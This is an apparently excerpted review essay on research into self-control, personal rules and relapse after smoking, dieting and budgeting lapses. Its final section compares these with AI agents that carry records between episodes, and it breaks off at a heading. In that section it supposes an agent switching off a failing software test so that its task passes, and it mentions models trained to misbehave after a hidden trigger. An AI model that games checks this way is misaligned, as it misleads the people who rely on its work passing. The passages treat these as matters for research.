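In the second week of the magazine experiment, 53 per cent of the people who had known about the second choice took a light magazine again, compared with 40 per cent of those who hadn't known. If the people who knew had simply wanted one treat and one worthwhile thing, and taken the treat first, they should have made up for it that week.

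The excuse worked best when the later choice was of the same kind. Of the women who expected to choose a film the following week, 63 per cent took the cookie, not significantly more than the 57 per cent of those who expected no further choice. Ainslie thinks that a choice sets a precedent only for choices a person regards as similar, and the promise to do better next time seems to be limited in much the same way.

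One of these experiments, by Khan and Dhar, closely resembles the thought experiment in which an angel fixes a smoker's future. Among women who would be free to choose their snack the following week, 70 per cent took a cookie today. The figure was 90 per cent among women told they would receive yogurt the following week, and 42.5 per cent among those told they would receive another cookie. On Ainslie's account, fixing the future removes any fear of setting a precedent, so it should encourage indulgence whichever snack is assigned. It did so only when the assigned snack was yogurt, the healthier option.

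Ainslie could answer that nobody's confidence in her future self-control depends on one free snack, so these women had no reason to fear setting a precedent. That defence is reasonable, but it means the experiment doesn't test his theory, and he would need to say how much must be at stake for an experiment to count as a test.

### Why the experiments disagree

The way Kirby and Guastello chose their sums explains part of the difference. Everyone in their experiment had just preferred the smaller, immediate sum, so the experiment could detect a series making people more patient but not more indulgent. Khan and Dhar's participants were more evenly split at the start, so their choices could shift in either direction.

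Khan and Dhar's results with money support this explanation. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control, the share taking the 100 rupees rose from 21 to 64 per cent when the choice would recur. Among those who scored low, it barely changed, going from 70 to 65 per cent. So the extra indulgence came from people who would normally have waited, and Kirby and Guastello's method would have excluded most of them. Similarly, Hofmeyr and colleagues found more patience only in smokers, who tend to discount more steeply.

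People's beliefs about the next choice matter too. In another cookie experiment by Khan and Dhar, 47 per cent of people who chose once took the cookie, compared with 90 per cent of those who knew they would choose again. When the experimenters added Kirby and Guastello's suggestion that today's choice was the best indication of next week's, the figure fell to 53 per cent.

This is the best evidence that seeing today's choice as a prediction restrains people, since the conditions that produced 90 and 53 per cent differed only in the statement about prediction. But the statement only brought people back to about where they would have been without thinking about next week. It took away an excuse, whereas Ainslie's theory says that a precedent should give people an additional reason to refuse. One could reply that people who choose once also know they will eat snacks again, so their choice is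 never completely isolated and they may already be treating it as a test case.

The stakes also differed. Khan and Dhar's participants expected one further choice, while Kirby and Guastello's expected four, with sums fitted to each person's preferences. In the earlier example of 60 units now or 100 tomorrow, four pairs were too few to favour waiting, even when a single choice was binding for all of them. Expecting one more cookie choice a week later should therefore do little to restrain anyone, though this doesn't explain why it made people more indulgent.

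Choosing a cookie is also a doubtful example of a self-control failure. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers don't consider it one. People saw a choice as a failure when it went against an important long-term goal and they expected to regret it. Khan and Dhar's participants did expect to feel guiltier about the cookie than about the yogurt, and the experiment with rupees involved no food. But none of the participants were required to have made a resolution. A dieter who had resolved to avoid sugar might respond to a series of desserts quite differently from a student collecting a free snack.

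### Foreseeing what one will learn

A person who fears setting a precedent must expect to draw a conclusion later from what she does now. In *Learning About One's Self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) studied how people learn from their own conduct. In the working paper, participants decided how much of a tedious task to do on each of two dates. In the week before each date, they predicted how much they would do and said how much they wanted to commit to.

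At first the participants were present-biased and didn't know it, so they expected to work more than they did. After the first date they adjusted their predictions about as much as the evidence justified. They learned just as well when the task on the second date was different. This counts against the idea that people are simply bad at learning how weak their will is, like the smoker in Heidhues and colleagues' model. If these participants had kept learning at the same rate, they would eventually have stopped overestimating how much they would work.

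However, they underestimated how much they would learn. This is a problem for both Ainslie's account and Bénabou and Tirole's, because the loss of confidence that follows a lapse can deter someone only if she foresees it. In the two-weekend example, a weak-willed woman sometimes resists her first craving if she thinks she is at least 74 per cent likely to remember a lapse. If she put the chance at 50 per cent, she would give in, even if she was certain to remember it. She would then lose confidence, though the prospect of losing it had not helped her resist.

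Ainslie's answer to Bulley and Schacter, that people can bargain without putting it into words, would apply here too. A person might then feel a restraint that doesn't appear in the forecasts she gives an experimenter. But even a wordless bargain involves some expectation about her later conduct, and careful enough questioning ought to reveal it. A better defence is that people who do a dull task for an experimenter on two dates have little reason to think about precedents. Someone on her fifth attempt to stop drinking has had more practice at foreseeing how she will feel after a lapse.

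### Acting for the sake of good news

People sometimes choose an act because of what they can infer from it about themselves. In an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984), which Bénabou and Tirole cite, people held a hand in very cold water. Some believed that tolerating this kind of pain was a sign of a healthy heart, and others believed it was a sign of an unhealthy one. The first group kept their hands in longer, and the second group took them out sooner.

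Keeping a hand in cold water does nothing for the heart, so these people were in the same position as the smoker whose future is already written in a sealed envelope. They put up with discomfort to get evidence about their hearts that they were producing themselves. A theory of behavior can make use of this tendency, even though philosophers may call it a mistake. If drinkers make the same mistake, an evening of abstinence will appeal to them partly as a sign of a strong will, apart from any effect on their later conduct.

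The experiment fits Prelec and Bodner's model, in which people care directly about what their choices reveal, better than Bénabou and Tirole's. The participants had no later temptation to prepare for, and the news was about their hearts, not their willpower.

People may also learn something different from an act of self-control than the models assume. *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice* (Sela, Berger and Kim, 2017) reports five experiments on how people infer their preferences from their choices. In one, people picked a car from five similar models and then unscrambled sentences. Most of the sentences contained words such as "willpower" and "disciplined" for some people, and words such as "indulge" and "impulsive" for others. Those given the willpower words were less inclined to say that the car reflected their preferences, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

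A similar drop appeared when people had just answered questions about using self-control, such as what they would order at a restaurant. The comparison groups had chosen between pasta and sushi or answered no questions, so the drop wasn't just an effect of thinking about impulsiveness. In another experiment, with paintings instead of cars, the effect appeared only among people who saw self-control as resisting their own desires, not among those who saw it as resisting outside distractions.

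These results concern preferences, whereas self-reputation is about strength of will. A woman who refuses a drink with great effort could conclude both that she loves wine and that she has a strong will. Still, when Sela and colleagues had people write about a past decision that had taken self-control, they rated how well it reflected what they had wanted at 4.1 out of 7, while those who wrote about an impulsive decision gave it 5.5. If a drinker thinks in the same way, she will see a lapse as much better evidence of what she really wants than an evening of restraint. It would then be harder for a rule to become part of her character than Ainslie suggests, at least while keeping it takes effort.

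Some restraint does seem to change how people see their desires. Mead and Patrick proposed that when people tell themselves they can have a temptation "some other time", they take this vague postponement as a sign that they don't want it very much. In their first experiment, postponing reduced people's desire for a treat they had chosen, and the lower desire statistically accounted for their eating less of it over the following week.

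This happened only when the experimenters induced people to postpone, not when they imposed the delay. Bénabou and Tirole's model makes a similar distinction, since a woman whom a clinic keeps sober learns nothing about her will. But Mead and Patrick's participants drew a conclusion about the treat rather than about their will. Someone who wants wine less doesn't need a stronger will to refuse it, so an experiment that records only later consumption can't show whether self-reputation was involved.

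People may also motivate themselves by changing what they believe about the benefits of effort. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked students in a large university course how much they thought studying would benefit them. The average answer rose by about 20 per cent as the exam approached and fell by about the same amount afterwards. The researchers used differences in exam dates to rule out news that reached everyone at once as the cause. They interpret the rise as a form of self-control, in which students adopt the beliefs they need in order to work. This field study included no lapses, but it describes an alternative explanation to self-reputation, because a student could keep a study rule this way without any view about her willpower.

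### The step nobody has isolated

Bénabou and Tirole wrote in 2004 that no study had focused directly on whether self-reputation makes people follow rules. In later experiments, Khan and Dhar changed what people believed about their next choice, and Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann examined what people learned from their last one. Neither study isolates the link between the two, where a person holds back today because a lapse would lower her confidence in her own will and so make her give in later.

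An experimenter could try to isolate it by giving some dieters an excuse. All the dieters would face the same dessert, but half would be told that almost everybody gives in to it, so for them eating it would be little evidence of a weak will. If fear for their self-reputation restrains dieters, those with the excuse should eat the dessert more often. But they might also do so because they would feel less guilty, or because, like Prelec and Bodner's man, they dislike bad news about themselves for its own sake.

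To separate these motives, the experimenter could tell half of each group that they will face another dessert next week. Guilt and dislike of bad news should make the excuse matter whether or not dieters expect a second dessert. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, it should matter more to those who expect one, because only they have a later self to encourage. The experimenter would also have to ask about confidence before the second dessert, and check whether the people who lapsed without an excuse had lost more confidence and gave in more often. The test would still be imperfect, because all the dieters will meet other desserts after they leave the laboratory.

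### Choosing to indulge in advance

The experimental evidence on people who restrain themselves too much has a similar gap. Kivetz and Simonson found that some airport travellers preferred a massage to a larger sum in cash, and the preference extended to other luxuries. Across 15 versions of the question, with prizes such as cruises, restaurant meals and fine wine, a median of 24 per cent chose the luxury over cash of equal or greater value.

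The real lottery for a spa treatment also suggests that hypothetical questions can misstate the size of an effect. Delaying the draw doubled the share of women who chose the spa when the prizes were real, but raised it only from 30 to 35 per cent in an imaginary lottery for the same prizes. Stein and Madden's bundling results may misstate the size of the effect for the same reason, because they used imaginary money.

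Another of Kivetz and Simonson's results is hard to explain by fear of looking weak to oneself. They asked travellers to choose a prize in an imaginary sweepstake, either $3,000 in cash or a European holiday worth $2,900. The holiday was chosen by 13 per cent when the chance of winning was one in 50, and by 36 per cent when it was one in a million.

Suppose a traveller wants the holiday but worries that choosing it would show her to be self-indulgent. She gets that bad news as soon as she chooses, whether or not she wins, but a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday is worth far less to her than a one-in-50 chance. Her worry should therefore make her choose the cash more often at long odds, but the travellers chose it less often. The theory could survive if people think that a choice with almost no chance of being carried out is almost no evidence about their character. Kivetz and Simonson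 suggest instead that a remote prize feels less concrete, which makes it less painful to give up the cash. They also cite other researchers who found the same effect and explained it by the pleasure of looking forward to a luxury, or by the way people weigh small probabilities. None of these three explanations involves a person's opinion of her own willpower.

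## Diaries, clinics and surveys: what happens after a lapse

Most people in those experiments had made no resolution they could break, but outside the laboratory many people have made one, at least about money. Zhang, Sussman and colleagues (2022), in *How Consumers Budget*, surveyed 3,826 American adults and found that 65.6 per cent kept a budget. Nearly three-quarters of the budgeters said they did so to avoid spending more than they earned, and over 90 per cent tracked their spending in separate categories. Only 59 per cent of budgeters kept a formal budget, for example in writing or on a website. The others kept theirs in their heads, where a breach is easier to overlook.

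It is harder to show that these rules restrain anyone. In the earlier survey of American pension fund members, many budgeters agreed that they would spend a great deal more without a budget, but more than half of these agreed only "somewhat". Wealthier members tended to budget less, perhaps because they had less need to watch their spending. A simple comparison of budgeters with non-budgeters could therefore make budgets look useless even if they worked.

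Purchases are better evidence than opinions. Bénabou and Tirole describe research by Heath and Soll in which students would pay less for entertainment if they had already bought some in the same period. Losing the same amount to a parking ticket didn't have this effect, so feeling poorer doesn't fully explain the result. Wertenbroch studied supermarket sales and found that tempting products, such as full-fat or high-tar versions, came in smaller packages at a higher unit price than their healthier counterparts. Bulk discounts also increased sales of the tempting versions less. Some shoppers seem to ration themselves by buying a little at a time, although a small packet is partly an external constraint, since it leaves nothing more in the house to eat or smoke.

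Some people may be too strict with themselves. In *Measuring Self Control Problems*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues surveyed highly educated adults and identified a significant group who consumed too little and became wealthy as a result. This fits the idea of a compulsive rule, but we can't tell from the survey whether these people feared looking weak to themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also asked budgeters what they would do if they overspent in one category. Over 87 per cent said they would adjust, either by changing their limits or by making up for it, for instance by spending less on something else. Asked about underspending their whole budget, 64 per cent said they would change nothing. People evidently treat a budget as a ceiling, and few expect to give it up after one breach. But the lapses were imaginary, and raising the limit counted as an adjustment. People can also make up for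 overspending the next month, but someone who has promised never to smoke again can't make up for a cigarette by smoking less the next day.

### The abstinence violation effect

Clinicians who treat addiction expect a lapse to do much more damage. The psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon gave the standard account in 1985. They argued that the guilt, self-blame and loss of confidence that follow a lapse help turn it into a relapse, and they called this reaction the abstinence violation effect.

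According to *Relapse Prevention*, an overview of Marlatt's model, how badly someone reacts to a lapse depends on how she explains it. A drinker who blames a personal failing feels guilty and may drink more to escape the guilt. If she also thinks the failing is permanent and affects everything she does, she may conclude that she will never be able to stop, and give up trying. A drinker who thinks she handled one difficult situation badly can instead prepare for the next one.

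Kirchner (2008), in *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation*, adds that, under the model, someone who resists one temptation should become more confident of resisting the next. He reports that about 85 to 95 per cent of smokers who lapse eventually relapse, but this usually takes days or weeks and includes several lapses.

*Postcessation Cigarette Use* (1990) followed 129 smokers for two years after they had successfully quit, and 92 of them reported smoking again. *Experimental model of smoking re-exposure* (Chornock, Stitzer and colleagues, 1992) cites the same study as finding that a second cigarette followed within 24 hours in 47 per cent of cases, and that the time from the first cigarette to regular smoking averaged 41 days, with wide variation. So a smoker's reaction to her lapse usually has time to affect whether she returns to regular smoking.

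Marlatt's account and the self-reputation model both include a loss of confidence after a lapse. Guilt plays a role only in Marlatt's account, and the drinker in the self-reputation model would stop trying even if she felt none. Evidence about guilt therefore bears only on Marlatt's account, while evidence about confidence bears on both.

### Lapses recorded within minutes

People who have relapsed may remember their first cigarette after quitting as worse than it seemed at the time. Researchers therefore give smokers who are trying to quit a hand-held computer and ask them to record each lapse as it happens.

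Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues, in *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations*, collected such records in 1997 from 105 people who had just lapsed and 35 who had stayed abstinent. As Marlatt had described, people's mood and confidence fell after a lapse, and they felt guilty and discouraged. But these reactions didn't follow the pattern the theory predicts. People who thought they could have controlled the cause of the lapse felt worse and guiltier. Otherwise, how people explained a lapse made no difference to their mood or confidence.

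How much people smoked during a lapse made no difference to how strongly they reacted to it, as one would expect if "no smoking" is a bright line that a single puff crosses as surely as a whole packet. How long they had been abstinent made no difference either, which is more surprising. A person with months of success has more to lose, but she also has better evidence that her will is strong, and the two effects could cancel out.

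Shiffman and colleagues also found that resisting a temptation didn't raise people's confidence, which counts against Marlatt's theory. This is less of a problem for Bénabou and Tirole, because in their basic model a fairly confident person learns nothing by resisting.

The evidence fits the model's account of excuses less well. According to the model, a hard day should excuse a lapse best within minutes, while the smoker can still be sure that the day was hard. Yet smokers who blamed their circumstances lost about as much confidence as those who blamed themselves. The study had only 105 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference. But if the result is right, people don't judge their lapses as carefully as the model assumes.

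None of this shows that the reactions lead to relapse. In 1996 Shiffman's group tested that directly with 133 people who had lapsed, and found that their reactions mostly did not predict who would relapse. Kirchner thought looking only at the first lapse might miss something, because reactions can change from one lapse to the next, so he analysed the records of 203 smokers who had lapsed at least once during seven weeks of monitoring in a trial of nicotine patches.

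The table shows how their reactions related to the time before the next lapse. A hazard ratio below 1 means that a higher score went with a slower return to smoking. For example, a ratio of 0.93 means that the rate of further lapses was about 7 per cent lower for each extra unit of confidence.

| Reaction | Hazard ratio for the next lapse | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after the first lapse | 0.93 | slower |
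| Confidence after each later lapse | 0.95 | slower |
| Self-blame after each later lapse | 0.99 | very slightly slower |
| Guilt that grew from lapse to lapse | 0.96 | slower |
| Mood that worsened from lapse to lapse | 1.05 | faster |

Reactions to the first lapse again did not predict who would relapse, but confidence predicted how quickly one lapse followed another. Self-blame and growing guilt were associated with slightly slower progression to the next lapse, the opposite of what Marlatt's theory predicts. Perhaps people who still feel guilty are still trying to quit.

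These results support the self-reputation account's claim that confidence matters after a lapse, and they suggest that guilt and self-blame don't drive relapse. Kirchner's figures for later lapses adjust for how each person reacted to the first one, so they don't merely reflect a lasting difference between confident and unconfident people. But a smoker whose cravings are fading has good reason to feel more confident and will also smoke less, so her confidence could predict her success without contributing to it.

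### How a lapse can predict a relapse without causing it

Every relapse begins with a lapse, so the figure of 85 to 95 per cent can't by itself show that a first cigarette is disastrous. To find out what a lapse does, we need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

Suppose that a hundred people quit smoking, and that smoking in one week has no effect on whether they smoke in the next. Fifty are strongly dependent on nicotine and have an 80 per cent chance of smoking in any given week. The other fifty are weakly dependent and have a 20 per cent chance. In the first week, forty of the strongly dependent people and ten of the weakly dependent people smoke. Of these fifty, thirty-four (68 per cent) smoke again in the second week, compared with sixteen (32 per cent) of the fifty who didn't smoke in the first. An observer would see that people who lapsed were more than twice as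 likely to smoke the following week, even though the lapse didn't cause the difference.

In *Postcessation Cigarette Use*, smokers' confidence before treatment was related to how long they took to go from their first cigarette after quitting to daily smoking. They reported that confidence before they had lapsed, so a lapse in that attempt couldn't have lowered it. They may have known how hard quitting would be for them.

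Tiredness could also cause both low confidence and relapse. *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse* describes a theory that the continuing effort of not smoking gradually wears down people's confidence and motivation. In a study of ex-smokers led by Hua Yong, 9.2 per cent had started smoking again two years later. According to Addiction's *Ex-smokers who relapse may simply be tired of the effort*, the odds of relapse were 1.64 times higher for those most tired of trying than for those least tired. Low confidence also predicted relapse, but less strongly than tiredness.

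One way to control for lasting differences between people is to compare each smoker's bad moments with her own better ones. Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues, in *Within-person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, reviewed 61 diary studies and pooled results from 19 of them. The odds of a lapse were about 4.5 times as high when cues such as the company of other smokers were present, and about 1.7 times as high when cravings were stronger. Bad moods made no statistically significant difference, which does not fit easily with the idea that people smoke to escape guilt. People lapsed less when they were more confident that they could abstain, but Perski and colleagues could only summarise those studies in words.

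They also warn that the studies were of low quality, and some measured the mood or craving at the same time as the lapse. A smoker who already has a lighter in her hand may well report little confidence. The comparison can't control for causes that change from day to day, such as an argument at work that shakes her confidence and makes her want a cigarette.

### Experiments that assign the lapse

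Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random who lapses. Chornock and colleagues recruited 67 smokers who had not smoked for three days. They asked 30 to smoke five cigarettes over the next few hours in their usual surroundings, and the other 37 to keep abstaining. After that everyone was free to smoke, though the researchers encouraged them not to.

Juliano, Donny and colleagues (2006), in *Experimental evidence for a causal relationship between smoking lapse and relapse*, added a comparison that separates the effect of smoking from the effect of nicotine. *Why does a lapse in smoking cessation so often lead to a relapse?* (2006), a psychology blog post, describes the design. Smokers stopped for four days as a practice attempt. One group then smoked five ordinary cigarettes, a second smoked five with almost no nicotine, and a third didn't smoke.

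Chornock's team had suggested trying smaller doses. Shadel, Martino and colleagues (2011), in *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers*, gave 63 people brief help to quit. After 48 hours without smoking, participants in one condition had to lapse by smoking two cigarettes of their favourite brand, while those in the other only had to wait 30 minutes.

| Experiment | Assigned lapse | Follow-up | Outcome after a lapse | Outcome without one |
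|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chornock and colleagues | five cigarettes | 5 days | none still abstinent | 16% still abstinent |
| Juliano and colleagues | five ordinary cigarettes | 6 days | 45% still abstinent | 70% still abstinent |
| Juliano and colleagues | five nicotine-free cigarettes | 6 days | 40% still abstinent | 70% still abstinent |
| Shadel and colleagues | two cigarettes | 14 days | relapse at 2.1 times the rate | (comparison group) |

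All three experiments suggest that a lapse makes further smoking more likely. Chornock's result is the weakest. More than half of both groups were smoking again within about five hours, and the 16 per cent who held out were only six people. The difference between the groups was statistically significant at the end, but not across the whole pattern of relapse. Shadel's estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase in the rate to a fourfold one.

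*Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* proposes a pharmacological explanation, in which a cigarette suppresses craving at first but undoes the changes the brain made during abstinence, so that craving later returns strongly. Two of the experiments fit this theory. Chornock's smokers reported much less craving just after their cigarettes, and Shadel and colleagues found that later surges of craving accounted for part of the faster relapse.

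But Juliano's smokers did no better when their cigarettes contained almost no nicotine. Doctors also use nicotine patches to prevent relapse in people who are trying to quit. So nicotine can't be the whole explanation. The taste of smoke and the feel of a cigarette in the hand may revive a craving through long association, even without the drug.

The experiments that Ainslie cites, in which people's craving depended on whether they believed they had drunk alcohol, support the same conclusion. Juliano's experiment doesn't separate belief from the act of smoking, because both lapse groups smoked five cigarettes. It shows that the harm didn't require nicotine, but not whether the habit or the thought of having lapsed caused it.

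A smoker who lights a cigarette because a researcher told her to learns nothing about the strength of her will, so the self-reputation model predicts that her confidence won't fall. Chornock and colleagues measured confidence after such a lapse and found that it didn't fall. A third of the people in each group, including the group that had just smoked, expected to stay abstinent for more than a month. Yet everyone in the group that smoked had relapsed within about two days. Lapses can therefore lead to relapse without any loss of confidence, so self-reputation can explain at most part of what happens after an ordinary lapse.

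These smokers did feel guiltier, even though they could blame the experiment. They may also have felt that, with their clean record gone, they had nothing left to protect. A trigger strategy could work this way, because a breach is whatever later selves treat as one, and they might count an assigned cigarette. Or the instruction to smoke may have seemed like permission to go on smoking. Chornock and colleagues think this unlikely because both groups were told the same thing about being free to smoke. However, only one group had been told to start.

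To isolate the effect of self-reputation, researchers would have to change what smokers conclude about themselves from a lapse without changing the lapse itself. They could wait until smokers who are trying to quit lapse, then tell a random half, truthfully, that many people who quit for good lapse along the way. If confidence matters, that half should afterwards be more confident and smoke less than the other half.

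### Broken diets

Dieters provide the best-known example of a small lapse turning into a large one. *The Psychology of Food Cravings* describes a 1970s experiment by Herman and Mack in which people drank a milkshake and then ate as much ice cream as they liked. Those who didn't normally restrict their eating ate less ice cream after the milkshake, presumably because they were fuller. Those who did restrict it, whom researchers call restrained eaters, ate more than they would have without the milkshake.

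Researchers later named this the "what-the-hell effect". Once the milkshake had broken the day's diet, restrained eaters saw no point in holding back. Self-reputation is again a poor explanation, since drinking a milkshake as part of an experiment was no sign of a weak will. A rule about the whole day seems a more natural explanation. They had already broken the rule for that day, so eating more ice cream made no difference to it, and they could start again in the morning. A dieter who counted each meal separately would have had more reason to stop.

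A broken diet is only one of the things that make restrained eaters overeat. *Overeating in Restrained and Unrestrained Eaters* also lists strong emotions, alcohol, distraction, and the mere sight or smell of tempting food. *Flexible or rigid control of eating scale* adds that good moods can have this effect as well as bad ones. Someone who overeats because she is distracted hasn't reasoned that her diet is already ruined. The milkshake might work partly in the same way, by giving dieters a strong taste of something they have been avoiding.

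"Restrained eater" is also a misleading label. People who score high on the questionnaires worry about their weight, but according to *The Psychology of Food Cravings*, the scores don't match how much people restrict what they eat. Some of the people in these experiments may therefore not have been on a diet.

People respond to lapses differently in everyday life than in the laboratory. When Tomiyama and colleagues had restrained eaters keep diaries, they didn't find that breaking a diet led to overeating afterwards. A person who eats a large lunch at work usually isn't offered unlimited free ice cream an hour later, and she has the rest of the day to make up for the lunch. People who budget say they would respond to overspending in much the same way.

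Dieters do seem to feel the distress Marlatt described. *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect* covers two diary studies by Carels and colleagues that compared lapses with randomly chosen moments. During lapses, dieters felt more guilt, worry and failure, and were less hopeful about succeeding. When they resisted a temptation, these feelings were no different from usual. Smokers showed the same pattern. The distress is well established in both groups, but whether it causes the next lapse is much less clear.

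### Forbidding every exception

If a lapse does harm, it seems sensible to forbid even the smallest one, as Britain's stop-smoking services do. NCSCT's *not a puff rule*, a briefing from the centre that trains their advisers, recommends asking smokers to promise not to take even one puff after their quit date. It argues that stopping abruptly under this rule gives better long-term results, and that continued smoking keeps the brain from readjusting. The services' official definition of a successful quit allows occasional cigarettes in the first two weeks, but the briefing tells advisers not to encourage them.

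Some ex-smokers describe keeping such a rule in terms close to Ainslie's. *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse* reports interviews with people who had switched to e-cigarettes. One thought that after another cigarette "I would just be straight back into it", and the interviews suggest that this belief helped some people to abstain. They had learned it from earlier attempts, in which an occasional cigarette had led back to ten a day. They may have been worried more about nicotine than about their willpower. Either way, the belief gives a person a strong reason to refuse the first cigarette, but if she smokes it anyway, she already expects to fail.

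One randomised trial tested this trade-off by comparing a traditional programme that insisted on absolute abstinence with a relapse-prevention programme that gradually taught smokers how to live without smoking. Smokers in the relapse-prevention programme tended to lapse sooner after quitting, but were more likely to quit again during the following year. After a year, about the same proportion of each group was abstinent. The strict rule seems to have postponed the first lapse and made it harder to recover from, much as the theory of personal rules predicts.

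Another trial suggests that a rule can be clear without forbidding everything at once. Researchers assigned each of 128 smokers to one of four ways of spending the three weeks before they quit.

| Before the quit date | Abstinent after a year |
|---|---|
| Smoked at fixed times, with longer and longer gaps | 44% |
| Smoked at fixed times, without cutting down | 32% |
| Smoked as usual, then stopped abruptly | 22% |
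| Cut down however they liked | 18% |

The two groups with a timetable did best, and those who cut down without one did worst. Ainslie's theory predicts this advantage for clear boundaries. A person who may smoke only at two and five o'clock knows at once if she has broken the rule, whereas someone who is just "cutting down" can always justify one more. But if the four groups were of equal size, each had only 32 people, so the gap between 44 and 22 per cent amounts to seven smokers. Practice in going without cigarettes for longer periods could also explain part of the result.

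Everyone in both trials was supposed to stop smoking completely eventually, so neither trial compares abstinence with moderation as a permanent goal. That comparison matters more for alcohol, because many people drink moderately all their lives. It would also test Dong's prediction that a moderate limit is more fragile than a rule of no drinking. Comparing drinkers who chose their own goal can't answer the question, because someone who has already failed to keep to two glasses is more likely to choose abstinence. A fair test would randomly assign similar drinkers to abstinence or a fixed limit, and count heavy drinking in both groups rather than any drinking, because the limit allows some.

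## Tests on AI systems that carry a record from one episode to the next

Researchers can randomly assign both a lapse and the memory of one to an AI system, whereas in studies of smoking they can assign only the lapse. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools that let it, for example, run code or book a flight. An experimenter can give an agent a false history, delete its true one, or run it a hundred times with one line of its record changed.

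Three things can carry an agent's past forward:

- The context is the text that the model reads before each output, including its own earlier outputs in the same episode.
- A memory file holds notes from earlier episodes, which software adds to the context of later ones.
- A training update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Past conduct then affects every later episode, though no episode contains a note about it.

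### What the analogy needs

Treating an AI system's episodes as successive selves is an analogy. The researchers cited below were mostly studying reliability or safety, and none tested a theory of personal rules. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a woman keeps her rule because she is present-biased, has to judge her willpower from a record that shows what she did but not why, and cares what her next self will conclude.

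Records that omit motives are easy to find. For example, an agent's memory file may note that it switched off a failing software test, but not why. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how notes become less accurate when software repeatedly summarises them. "Switched off a test because the server was down" could shrink to "switched off a test" and then to "tends to switch off tests". An agent may also have some information about its dispositions without any record. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites work on models that researchers had trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger. Those models agreed that some odd feature of a user's message affected their behaviour.

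Present bias is harder to find. Runs of a model with the same weights have the same tendencies, and the passing of time alone gives a later run no reason to choose differently from an earlier one. Training might produce present bias if it rewards each run only for what it achieves before it ends. An agent trained this way might disable a failing test to finish its task and leave the bug for the next run. This would resemble present bias only if the same agent would forbid the shortcut when writing a rule for later runs. Otherwise the agent is consistently impatient. An experimenter could test this by asking for the rule first and offering the shortcut later.

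An agent that cared what its next run concluded would choose its acts partly for their effect on whoever reads the record. None of the experiments below varied whether a run expected a later run to read its record. In several, the researchers wrote the record themselves, so no earlier run made any choices. These experiments can show how a recorded lapse affects later conduct, but not whether expecting a record to be read prevents lapses.

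### Mistakes in the same conversation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. A model with 99 per cent accuracy at every step would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below even within 15 steps.

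The models' accuracy might have fallen just because the text was getting longer. To check, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long text better, and those with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But even the largest models got worse as the share of errors rose.

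By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever their history when reasoning was switched on, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to those answers. Models without reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns. That works for a running total, but not for an agent that needs an instruction from an hour ago. Telling models to check their previous answer first had mixed results.

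The pattern may extend beyond sums. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that roughly 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the failures, respectively, resembled this pattern, although they admit such judgments are subjective.

Theories of personal rules also predict that one lapse makes the next more likely, but nobody tempted these models, and they had no rule to give up. It is enough to suppose that a program that has learned to continue texts will tend to follow a text full of errors with another error. This partly resembles how a drinker forecasts her conduct from her record, but it has no counterpart to her discouragement. She stops trying because she thinks she would fail anyway, whereas the model saves no effort by getting a sum wrong.

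### An essay that looks freely chosen

In the self-reputation model, a woman learns nothing about her will while a clinic keeps her sober. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether a similar distinction between imposed and chosen behavior affects GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay, rely on its broad knowledge, and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In the first experiment, with 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly toward the position the essay had argued.

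The second experiment had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told the model which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. This is a standard method in research on cognitive dissonance, in which people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

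| Essay | Model told what to write | Model told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The shift from the unrelated-essay baseline was about a third larger in both directions when the model had a nominal choice. Ordering the model to write the essay reduced the shift much less than it does in people, whose attitudes usually change little when they write under orders. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays and found that differences in quality didn't account for the effect. They interpret the result as imitation of a human pattern and don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious.

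Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment three times and in some conditions supplied the essay themselves. The ratings followed the essay whoever had written it, which is a serious problem for the idea that the model was adjusting its attitudes to its own act. But they didn't repeat the second experiment, so their data don't explain the effect of choice. They point out that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's output in surprising ways, and the two sets of instructions did differ. Lehr and colleagues answer in their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only mimicry, and offer new data against the criticism.

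An experiment that varied both authorship and choice would be more useful for the theory of self-reputation. If an essay supplied to the model has as much effect as one it "chose" to write, then a breach recorded in an agent's file might affect later runs in the same way no matter who committed it. The record would then influence the agent without serving as evidence about the agent itself.

### Notes from earlier episodes

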